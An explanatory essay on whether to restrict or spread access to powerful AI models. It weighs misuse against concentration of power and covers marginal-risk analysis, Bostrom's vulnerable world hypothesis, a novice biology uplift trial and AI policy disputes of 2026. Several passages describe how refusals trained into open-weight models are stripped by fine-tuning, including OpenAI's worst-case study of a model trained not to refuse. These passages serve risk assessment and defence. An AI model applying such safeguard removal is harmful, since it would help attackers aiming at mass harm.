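# Restricting access to powerful AI or spreading it: misuse against concentration of power

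## Why do misuse and concentration of power call for opposite policies on AI access?

An AI developer that has trained a powerful model must decide how much access to give other people. It can keep the model for its own staff, let customers use it over the internet, or publish it so that anyone can make a copy. Much of the argument over that decision comes from two fears. One is misuse, the deliberate use of AI by a person or group to cause serious harm. The other is concentration of power, in which a small group's control of AI gives it power that others can no longer check. Misuse becomes more likely as more people hold a dangerous capability, but limiting it to fewer people concentrates power, so a policy that changes the number of holders tends to reduce one danger and increase the other. Two people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about releasing it if one is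 more afraid of those who might misuse it and the other of those who would control it.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in late September 2026 that a Chinese model called GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution about releasing such open models, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to produce more of them. Both men have a commercial interest in the outcome. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told the magazine that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

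### What a developer gives up by publishing a model

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output for any input. Whoever has the weights has, for most purposes, the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

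In a closed model, the weights stay with the developer. Users reach the model through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs on servers the developer controls, and users receive only its answers. Because every exchange passes through these servers, the developer can apply safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with harm. Some are part of the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others are added around it, such as filters on questions and answers, monitoring of each customer's activity, and account bans. Anthropic, for example, screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work. A developer can also fix a newly found weakness for every user at once, or withdraw the model.

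An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The download does not include the developer's filters, monitoring or bans. The refusals trained into the model remain, but Bengio and colleagues report that users can remove them, for instance by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on new examples). The developer also cannot recall a release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere, and nobody can make the holder of an old copy install a safer version.

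Closed and open models differ in how much control the developer has, but the difference is one of degree. Attackers still get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate, as Bengio and colleagues note, and thieves may steal weights that a developer meant to keep. Nor can everyone who downloads an open-weight model run it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. Still, a closed model gives its developer the chance to notice abuse and act on it. For people who fear the developer more than the abuser, the same facts are a reason to release the weights. A hospital or a newspaper that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data to itself, and no company can cut it off.

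### The range of access

Several arrangements lie between secrecy and full publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale. The table combines the two and adds a row for vetted partners.

| Access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
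| Vetted partners | Chosen organisations use the model through the developer | Pick, watch and drop each user | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview |
| Public app | Anyone can type in requests | Filter, monitor, ban, withdraw | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Build the model into other software and, on some services, fine-tune it | The same, and limit the rate of requests | Claude 4; GPT-5, with fine-tuning |
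| Open weights | Download, run, modify and pass on the model | Set licence terms, which are hard to enforce | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open source | All of that, and study or rebuild the model from its data and code | Almost nothing | OLMo, Pythia |

The largest step in widening access is from an API to open weights, because after it a developer that has let in too many people can no longer reverse the decision. Structured access (use on the developer's conditions, without the weights) avoids that step, and staged release (wider access in stages, with checks between them) delays it. Vetting people is much less effective when they receive the weights than when they only use a service. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers and others it approved case by case, and within about a week somebody had leaked them to the public.

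"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights", although many people use the two interchangeably. An open-source release must include enough of the training data and code for others to study and reproduce the work. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) counts OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the collective EleutherAI, as open source in this sense. Such models are unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data required by the standard definition. The distinction matters little for misuse, because an attacker needs only the weights. It matters more for concentration of power, because people who can run a model but not rebuild it still depend on its maker for the next one.

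### Misuse, accident and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) contributed a good deal to the vocabulary of this debate. Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accident, where an accident is a system behaving in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as the act of a criminal or a careless engineer. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. They therefore also proposed a structural perspective, which covers harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and the balance of power, without any one culprit or malfunction. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On one reading of the war's origins, the trains ran as designed, but interlocking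 timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped to bring about a war that few had sought.

Someone who sees a problem as misuse will try to change the malicious person's motives or access to the tool. But if they see the problem as structural, they will doubt that removing one bad actor changes much, and will look to rules and institutions that change everybody's behaviour together.

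Concentration of power is partly a structural risk and partly a misuse risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list monopoly among AI's structural effects. It could arise without anyone intending it, if AI rewards size and big companies pull away from small ones. But a faction could also deliberately use AI to seize power. This would be misuse by the people whom a policy of restricted access trusts, and vetting users does not protect against those who do the vetting. *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one route to such a seizure, in which AI can replace human labour and a small group with a large AI workforce no longer needs the cooperation of many other people.

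Having powerful AI in few hands is not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably asks anyone predicting disaster from concentrated power to explain how influence turns into harm and why the usual means of correction fail. Those who predict disaster from misuse should give a comparable account. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, list what it would have to show: that malicious people learn of the capability and believe in it, have the skill and resources to turn it into a working weapon, and benefit enough to keep using it.

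### One model, fifty firms or everyone

Suppose a developer has a model that finds security flaws in software. The same output can help someone repair a flaw or exploit it. The developer is choosing between publishing the weights and giving fifty firms access through its own servers.

Suppose, for illustration, that a million people could run the published model and one in ten thousand of them would attack somebody with it, which makes a hundred attackers. If each of the fifty firms instead puts twenty employees on the work, a thousand people have access. At the same rate, the expected number of attackers is 0.1, or roughly a one in ten chance that there is any attacker at all. The number of potential defenders also drops, from almost a million to about a thousand. Reducing the number of users alone shrinks both groups by the same factor, so the case for the fifty firms has to rest on selection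 and supervision. The developer picks organisations with much to protect and little reason to attack, and can see what they do with the model. Even then, the restriction works only until somebody else builds an equally good model.

A few defenders with access to a model can also protect many people without it. When the maker of a widely used operating system uses the model to find and repair a flaw, its customers are safer even if they never use the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly fifty organisations through Project Glasswing. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Two hundred well-chosen defenders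 can therefore protect a great many people, but Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Access alone would not be enough for them, because checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them.

The two choices differ most in their effect on the developer. If it publishes the weights, it keeps its expertise and perhaps a head start, but it can no longer choose the model's users or set its price, and competitors can build on its work. If it gives access only to the fifty firms, it decides who may use the model and on what terms. It also decides which companies learn of their weaknesses first, and a firm left off the list may lose business to a rival that is on it. The developer also holds a tool for breaking into other people's systems, and outsiders have little means of checking how it uses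 that tool. It has this power even if its intentions are good. Anthropic made each new partner meet its security requirements before gaining access, as a careful company should, and in doing so it exercised the kind of power that worries people who fear concentration of power.

A developer that starts by giving fifty firms access to a model can still publish it later, but it cannot undo publication. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the access ratchet, and it is a good reason to begin narrowly when the danger is unclear. However, concentrated power may also be hard to reverse. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe people who use disinformation to win office and then use the office to block countermeasures. A gatekeeper with enough influence could protect its position in a similar way, so restricted access stays reversible only while someone other than the gatekeeper can reverse it.

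The idea of such a list predates the models that made it urgent. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that trusted organisations might share AI tools with each other for discovering vulnerabilities, and asked how long central control of access could last as computing power and expertise spread.

### Who may use a model, who may modify it, and who decides

"Access" to AI can mean wider use, wider participation in development or wider participation in governance, and people often confuse the three. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) treats them as separate goals, along with a fourth, the sharing of profits, in its analysis of what companies mean when they promise to democratise AI. Progress on one of these goals can set back another.

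A public app may serve hundreds of millions of people while one company keeps complete control of the model behind it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a figure of 88% for the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in business use of language models through APIs in 2025. Many firms had access, but nearly all of them depended on the same three suppliers. Wide use therefore does little to reduce the fear of concentrated power and may even increase it. People can also benefit from a model they never use. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which someone malicious could use to design toxins. A few pharmaceutical researchers could run it under supervision, and everyone could have the medicines.

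Fears of misuse and of concentrated power conflict most directly over the right to modify a model. The same right that lets a community adapt a model to a language no large company serves also lets a criminal remove the model's refusals. A developer can grant part of this right through a fine-tuning service without releasing the weights, but the developer then decides which changes to permit.

Openness is a less complete answer to the question of who decides than its advocates sometimes suggest. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended publishing its model by arguing that no unelected central body should control such powerful technology. Seger and colleagues observe that he was explaining why his company released the model, not who should make such a decision. One firm's choice to publish binds everyone else just as a choice to withhold does, and more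 permanently. If the public had a real say, it might choose restriction, as it does with certain medicines. Most proposals still leave the decision to the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes the standard schemes for graded release for this, and proposes that regulators run the tiers instead.

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) gave an early statement of the whole trade-off in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. That February, OpenAI had announced that it would hold back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use, and researchers disagreed about whether this was responsible or a publicity stunt. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that caution is also risky, because less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. They thought accountable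 institutions could ease the conflict by ensuring that laboratories do not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also attributed some of the disagreement between the two sides to values. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, later reached a similar view of the dispute over open models, concluding that people fall back on their initial priorities where the effects are uncertain. But Whittlestone and Ovadya traced much of the disagreement to beliefs that evidence could change, such as how great each danger is and how soon more harmful systems will arrive. People also disagree about whether withholding a model achieves anything when another group may soon build and publish its equal, or whether even a short delay gives defenders useful time.

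## Why does the danger of misuse lead people to restrict access?

The case for restricting access rests mainly on a few very destructive attackers, and much less on the fraud and petty crime that any new tool brings. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI capabilities would let one person or a small group cause mass harm.
2. Among many people with such a capability, a few will try to use it that way.
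3. One success may be catastrophic.
4. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.
5. Therefore developers or governments should limit access to models with these capabilities before the weights spread.

The conclusion applies only to models with dangerous capabilities. Someone can accept all of it and still want most models published.

### Ability and motive

Biological weapons are the usual example. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei observes that mass killing takes both ability and motive, and that few people have both. Someone who could make and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality and a career to lose. Exceptions are rare, though Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, was one. A disturbed loner may have the motive but cannot make a virus. Amodei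 fears that a model could guide him through the work over weeks or months and help when a step goes wrong, much as technical support does with a computer. He thinks there may be many malicious people of average ability, and if they get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

Like Amodei's company, other AI developers and the official testing institutes of Britain and the United States now treat a major terrorist attack aided by AI as a credible concern, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center.

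It is harder to establish that anyone will try. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that because any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, whether from hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, a large enough population will contain people who do. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Amodei takes seriously a related objection, which he calls the best one, that a model may be useful for an attack in principle without bad actors being inclined to use it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing most individual attackers as disturbed people whose behaviour is unpredictable. That makes it hard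 to guess how many would complete a slow, technical plan.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose that M people each make one attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that each succeeds with probability q. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^M. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^M

The table uses invented numbers to show how this behaves.

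| Attempts (M) | q = 0.01% | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

When the chance of disaster is small, it is roughly M × q, the number of attempts times the success rate of each. Cutting the number of attempts tenfold then helps as much as cutting the success rate tenfold. Restricting access reduces M, while refusals and filters mostly reduce q. When M × q is large, a tenfold cut in either reduces the chance of disaster by a smaller factor. With a thousand attempts at 1% each, stopping nine in ten still leaves a 63% chance of disaster.

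Bostrom notes that the probability of disaster approaches certainty as the number of independent actors grows. But attempts that rely on the same model may not be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model's advice is good enough for each attempt to succeed 1% of the time, and a 90% chance that it works for nobody. The average success rate is 0.1%, so if a thousand attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. The true figure is just under 10%, and extra attackers can't raise it above 10%, because there is a 90% chance that every attempt fails. Disaster therefore becomes nearly certain with enough users only if the model's advice works.

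*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how much AI could raise the risk of an epidemic, considering only viruses engineered by individuals and very small groups. Its model multiplies the number of people of a given type by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. In one scenario, AI enables another ten in every hundred science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning the attack. The number of people able to make such a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. Without further precautions, the chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The median estimate from six subject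 experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) was somewhat lower, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year.

These figures are very uncertain, and Righetti's own range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13%. But they do show that the argument depends most on its weakest premise, that a few people will try. Righetti gives an attack a one in five chance of becoming an epidemic, so a 1% annual risk implies roughly one serious attempt every twenty years, from nearly a million able people. If ten times as many of them tried, the annual risk would be about 10%. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean about one person among Righetti's 981,000. Bostrom's figure is a share of people and Righetti's is a yearly rate of attempts, but the gap between them suggests how little anyone knows. Laboratory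 trials can measure whether a model helps a graduate make a virus, but not how many graduates would want to, and past cases are few.

Even a low probability of misuse matters because so many people could die. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths. Publishing a model increases the danger because it is permanent, and a risk of 1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade. The developer of a closed model can cut that period of risk short, but after publication the risk falls only as fast as society's defences improve.

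### The vulnerable world

Bostrom extends this reasoning well beyond AI models. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom thinks that if glass, metal and a battery had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion, hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city.

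Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing illegal acts, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves (the "apocalyptic residual"). By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

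In Bostrom's analysis, reducing the number of potential attackers helps less than the formula suggests. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and if a single attacker is enough, cutting the number of attackers from a thousand to five hundred changes little. Bostrom treats each factor of ten in the number of attackers required as about equally likely. He estimates that halving the number of potential attackers, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would lower the risk by only 5% or 10%. Halving is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, which is 5% to 10% of a range covering three to six such factors. The same applies to halving the number of people with access.

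He concludes that general protection would require policing that stops practically every attempt. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers step in. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part, since somebody could start a pandemic from a single refuge. The scheme therefore also needs a global authority able to compel states, though the hypothesis itself would allow a single dominant superpower to fill that role. Governments would have to build the system beforehand, because a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of warning.

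One objection is that this solution would itself concentrate power to an extreme degree, and Bostrom concedes much of this. Such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He calls a system that governments build but hold in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before it operates. He claims only to have found one considerable reason for surveillance and global governance, and doesn't judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them. But even a small risk of abuse adds up over time. If, hypothetically, such a system had a 1% chance each year of falling to someone who would abuse it, the chance over fifty years would be about 40%.

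In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive basic research should continue forever. He thinks any replacement should preserve most of the benefits of a liberal society, and he would like markets to reward protective technologies, perhaps with the help of a tax on the harms AI causes. He also describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear. He thinks many disagreements about catastrophic risk come from different beliefs about which of the two worlds we live in.

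Restricting access to AI models is a far milder policy than the panopticon. Bostrom also discusses partial measures, and one of them closely resembles keeping a model closed. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anybody being able to buy a DNA synthesis machine. But he expects such measures to cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while. Anyone who fully accepts his reasoning has to hope that restriction will give people enough time to develop better defences, or be ready to accept much heavier control later.

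### Chips, weights and safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), offers a more practical plan for buying time. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They model their plan on nonproliferation, the effort to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. They would let a technology spread widely if it favours defenders, and limit it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They would restrict AI that can engineer viruses or attack power and water systems, because cures take a long time to develop and operators of old infrastructure may leave software flaws unfixed for years.

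People who want to restrict access begin with the advanced chips that developers need to train and run large models. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the recipient, and would have to report resales. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country, or stop working unless it regularly received fresh permission. These controls do less to limit a model that is already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. If chips need permission to run, whoever grants it could also shut down other people's computers by withholding it.

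Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that developers protect model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees by vetting staff and giving access only to those who need it. They do not call for security strong enough to stop a superpower, which they think would take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They think publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival state, because terrorists are much more likely than such a state to build bioweapons. They therefore want an international agreement against releasing the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist.

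For models that people use through a developer's service, Hendrycks and colleagues propose combining trained refusals, filters and monitoring with identity checks, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could get help that a new anonymous account could not. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would be partly liable if someone used their models to cause a catastrophe. They prefer liability to licensing because good practice changes every year. They expect each layer to fail sometimes and rely on the others to catch what it misses, which works less well if one trick defeats several layers. They call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and intend it to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

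### Amodei's position in July 2026

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

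His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. So one of the best-known advocates of caution about open models is mainly worried about concentrated power. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether the weights are open, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. His secondary fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems (acting against their developers' intentions). He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk of these harms than closed ones, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

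Amodei wants three other measures. First, the United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling. Second, it should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. He says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leading American models. Third, all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety tests before release. He adds that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

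David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Limits on chips and distillation would hold back some of its competitors. But the tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models, and Amodei opposed a ban that he acknowledged would have protected American AI companies from competition. He did not say in his statement what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If a government could block its release, the tests would amount to a ban on that model.

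Most advocates of restriction now target particular capabilities or models rather than seeking a general ban on open weights. Even inside the US government, where a general ban had some support, the White House reportedly preferred to ban specific Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The framework the White House adopted in August was more permissive still. Companies can volunteer their closed models for government review, but the framework doesn't cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

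## How much extra danger does releasing a model's weights create?

The safety tests that Amodei wants would need a standard for deciding which open-weight models are too dangerous to publish. The relevant measure is marginal risk, which is the expected harm if the developer publishes the model minus the expected harm if it doesn't. A model's raw ability to help with harm is a poor standard because much harmful information is in libraries and on websites, and many capable models and other tools are available, so a release may add little to what an attacker can already do. Nobody ever observes both outcomes, so every figure for marginal risk is an estimate that depends on the comparison the estimator chose.

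### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard method for assessing this danger. It adapts the method from how computer-security specialists analyse threats, and tries its six steps on two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
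| 1. Threat: who would do what, and with what resources? | Hackers, small groups or states automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk: what happens without open models? | Attackers have long had automated tools, some of them free | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; people used one Telegram bot to make over 100,000 images |
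| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take images down, but little stops people from making them |
| 4. Added risk: what do open models change? | No known case of successful malicious use | Amateurs can make images of a chosen person, and several real incidents have followed |
| 5. Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models, and have better access to their own systems | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop and are already widespread |
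| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Safeguards on future models will not affect those already released |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. Nobody can recall the weights in either case, so irreversibility alone does not determine how dangerous a release is. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. One had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues added that a study with such a gap isn't necessarily wrong, but it does not by itself show that open models increase the danger.

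Most of the difficulty is in the fourth step. An analyst can compare an open model with a search engine, with existing open models, or with the same model behind an API, and each comparison may give a different answer. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the API version is safe, since its safeguards also fail.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) says the first step gets too little attention. Developers often don't say which attacker they have in mind. Zhang would have them specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. Otherwise, two studies of the same model can reach opposite conclusions simply because one team had a student in mind and the other a state laboratory.

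The framework also has limits that Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It cannot assess threats that nobody has thought of. It also does not compare the added danger with the benefits of releasing a model or the harm of withholding it, so it leaves out concentration of power. A low marginal risk is a good reason to release a model, but release could still be right when the marginal risk is high.

### Many small increments

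Suppose that each new open model raises the danger by 10%. No single release looks alarming, but after twenty the danger is about 6.7 times what it was at the start (1.1^20). The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this a "boiling frog" scenario. Its remedy was to decide on a tolerable level of risk first, then measure each release against that fixed level as well as against the previous model. It added that better defences could keep marginal risk low even while models improve.

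The objection is correct. If every developer judges its releases against its rivals' models, each release helps to justify the next. Some developers accept this. In an August 2025 paper, OpenAI justified an open-weight release partly by noting that comparable open models already existed. Its researchers also warned in the paper that a series of such releases could bring open models to dangerous levels without any clear jump.

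But once a model above a fixed limit is public, stopping a second developer from publishing an equally capable one protects almost nobody. The limit does the most good when it applies to whoever would be first to publish at a new level of capability, and that developer also has the least evidence about what will happen after release.

Open-weight models lack agreed risk thresholds, one of the gaps that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, jointly wrote the framework. They argue that an open-weight developer should set its warning thresholds at lower levels of capability than a closed developer would, because it cannot step in after release. This is a notable concession from Z.ai, which has an obvious interest in continuing to publish its models'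 weights.

### The American decision to wait

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department for advice in an executive order of October 2023. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) handled the request and received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (July 2024) used marginal risk as its measure. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against benchmarks and thresholds, and be ready to act. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting weights "at this time" while preserving the option to do so later.

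This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but NTIA itself pointed out a weakness in the plan. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability, which could be too late for open weights.

Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. During 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out, through testing, that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. Government institutes now publish direct comparisons of open and closed models, which is close to the monitoring that NTIA asked for.

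The United States has built much of the monitoring that the plan calls for, but very little of the last part, a way to act on the results. Zhang finds that governments recognise restricting open releases as one of the strongest available safeguards but have no clear mechanism for doing so. The White House framework of August 2026 does not cover open models.

### Biology

The best direct evidence on novices comes from a trial in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

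Both groups worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that is not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three core tasks in advance as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the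 tasks estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers on the hardest planning task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

This result is reassuring, but less so than it first appears. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

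The range of uncertainty around the main result also runs up to a factor of 2.62. That would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, or roughly ten more successes per hundred people. Righetti, who is also one of the trial's senior authors, assumed a gain of about that size among science and engineering graduates in his scenario of a much higher epidemic risk. The comparison is rough because the participants and the virus were different, but the trial's finding of "no significant difference" is still compatible with the effect that people fear.

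The trial differed from a real attack in other ways, some of which made the task easier and some harder. A real attacker would have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory and join the separate steps together, which the participants did not. But a real attacker could also study at home, ask other people for advice and take longer than eight weeks. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier.

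The models in the trial were all closed, but with the classifiers off, participants were in much the same position as someone running an equally capable open-weight model. The trial is therefore fair evidence about open models of that ability, but weak evidence about the better ones that came later.

OpenAI studied a far more capable attacker before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as it could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. After a first round of training to stop refusals, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its other abilities. They then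 trained it on biology, with a web browser and expert material.

The modified model improved substantially. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and lower on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often only slightly. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

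A model meets OpenAI's internal "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach this threshold. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small.

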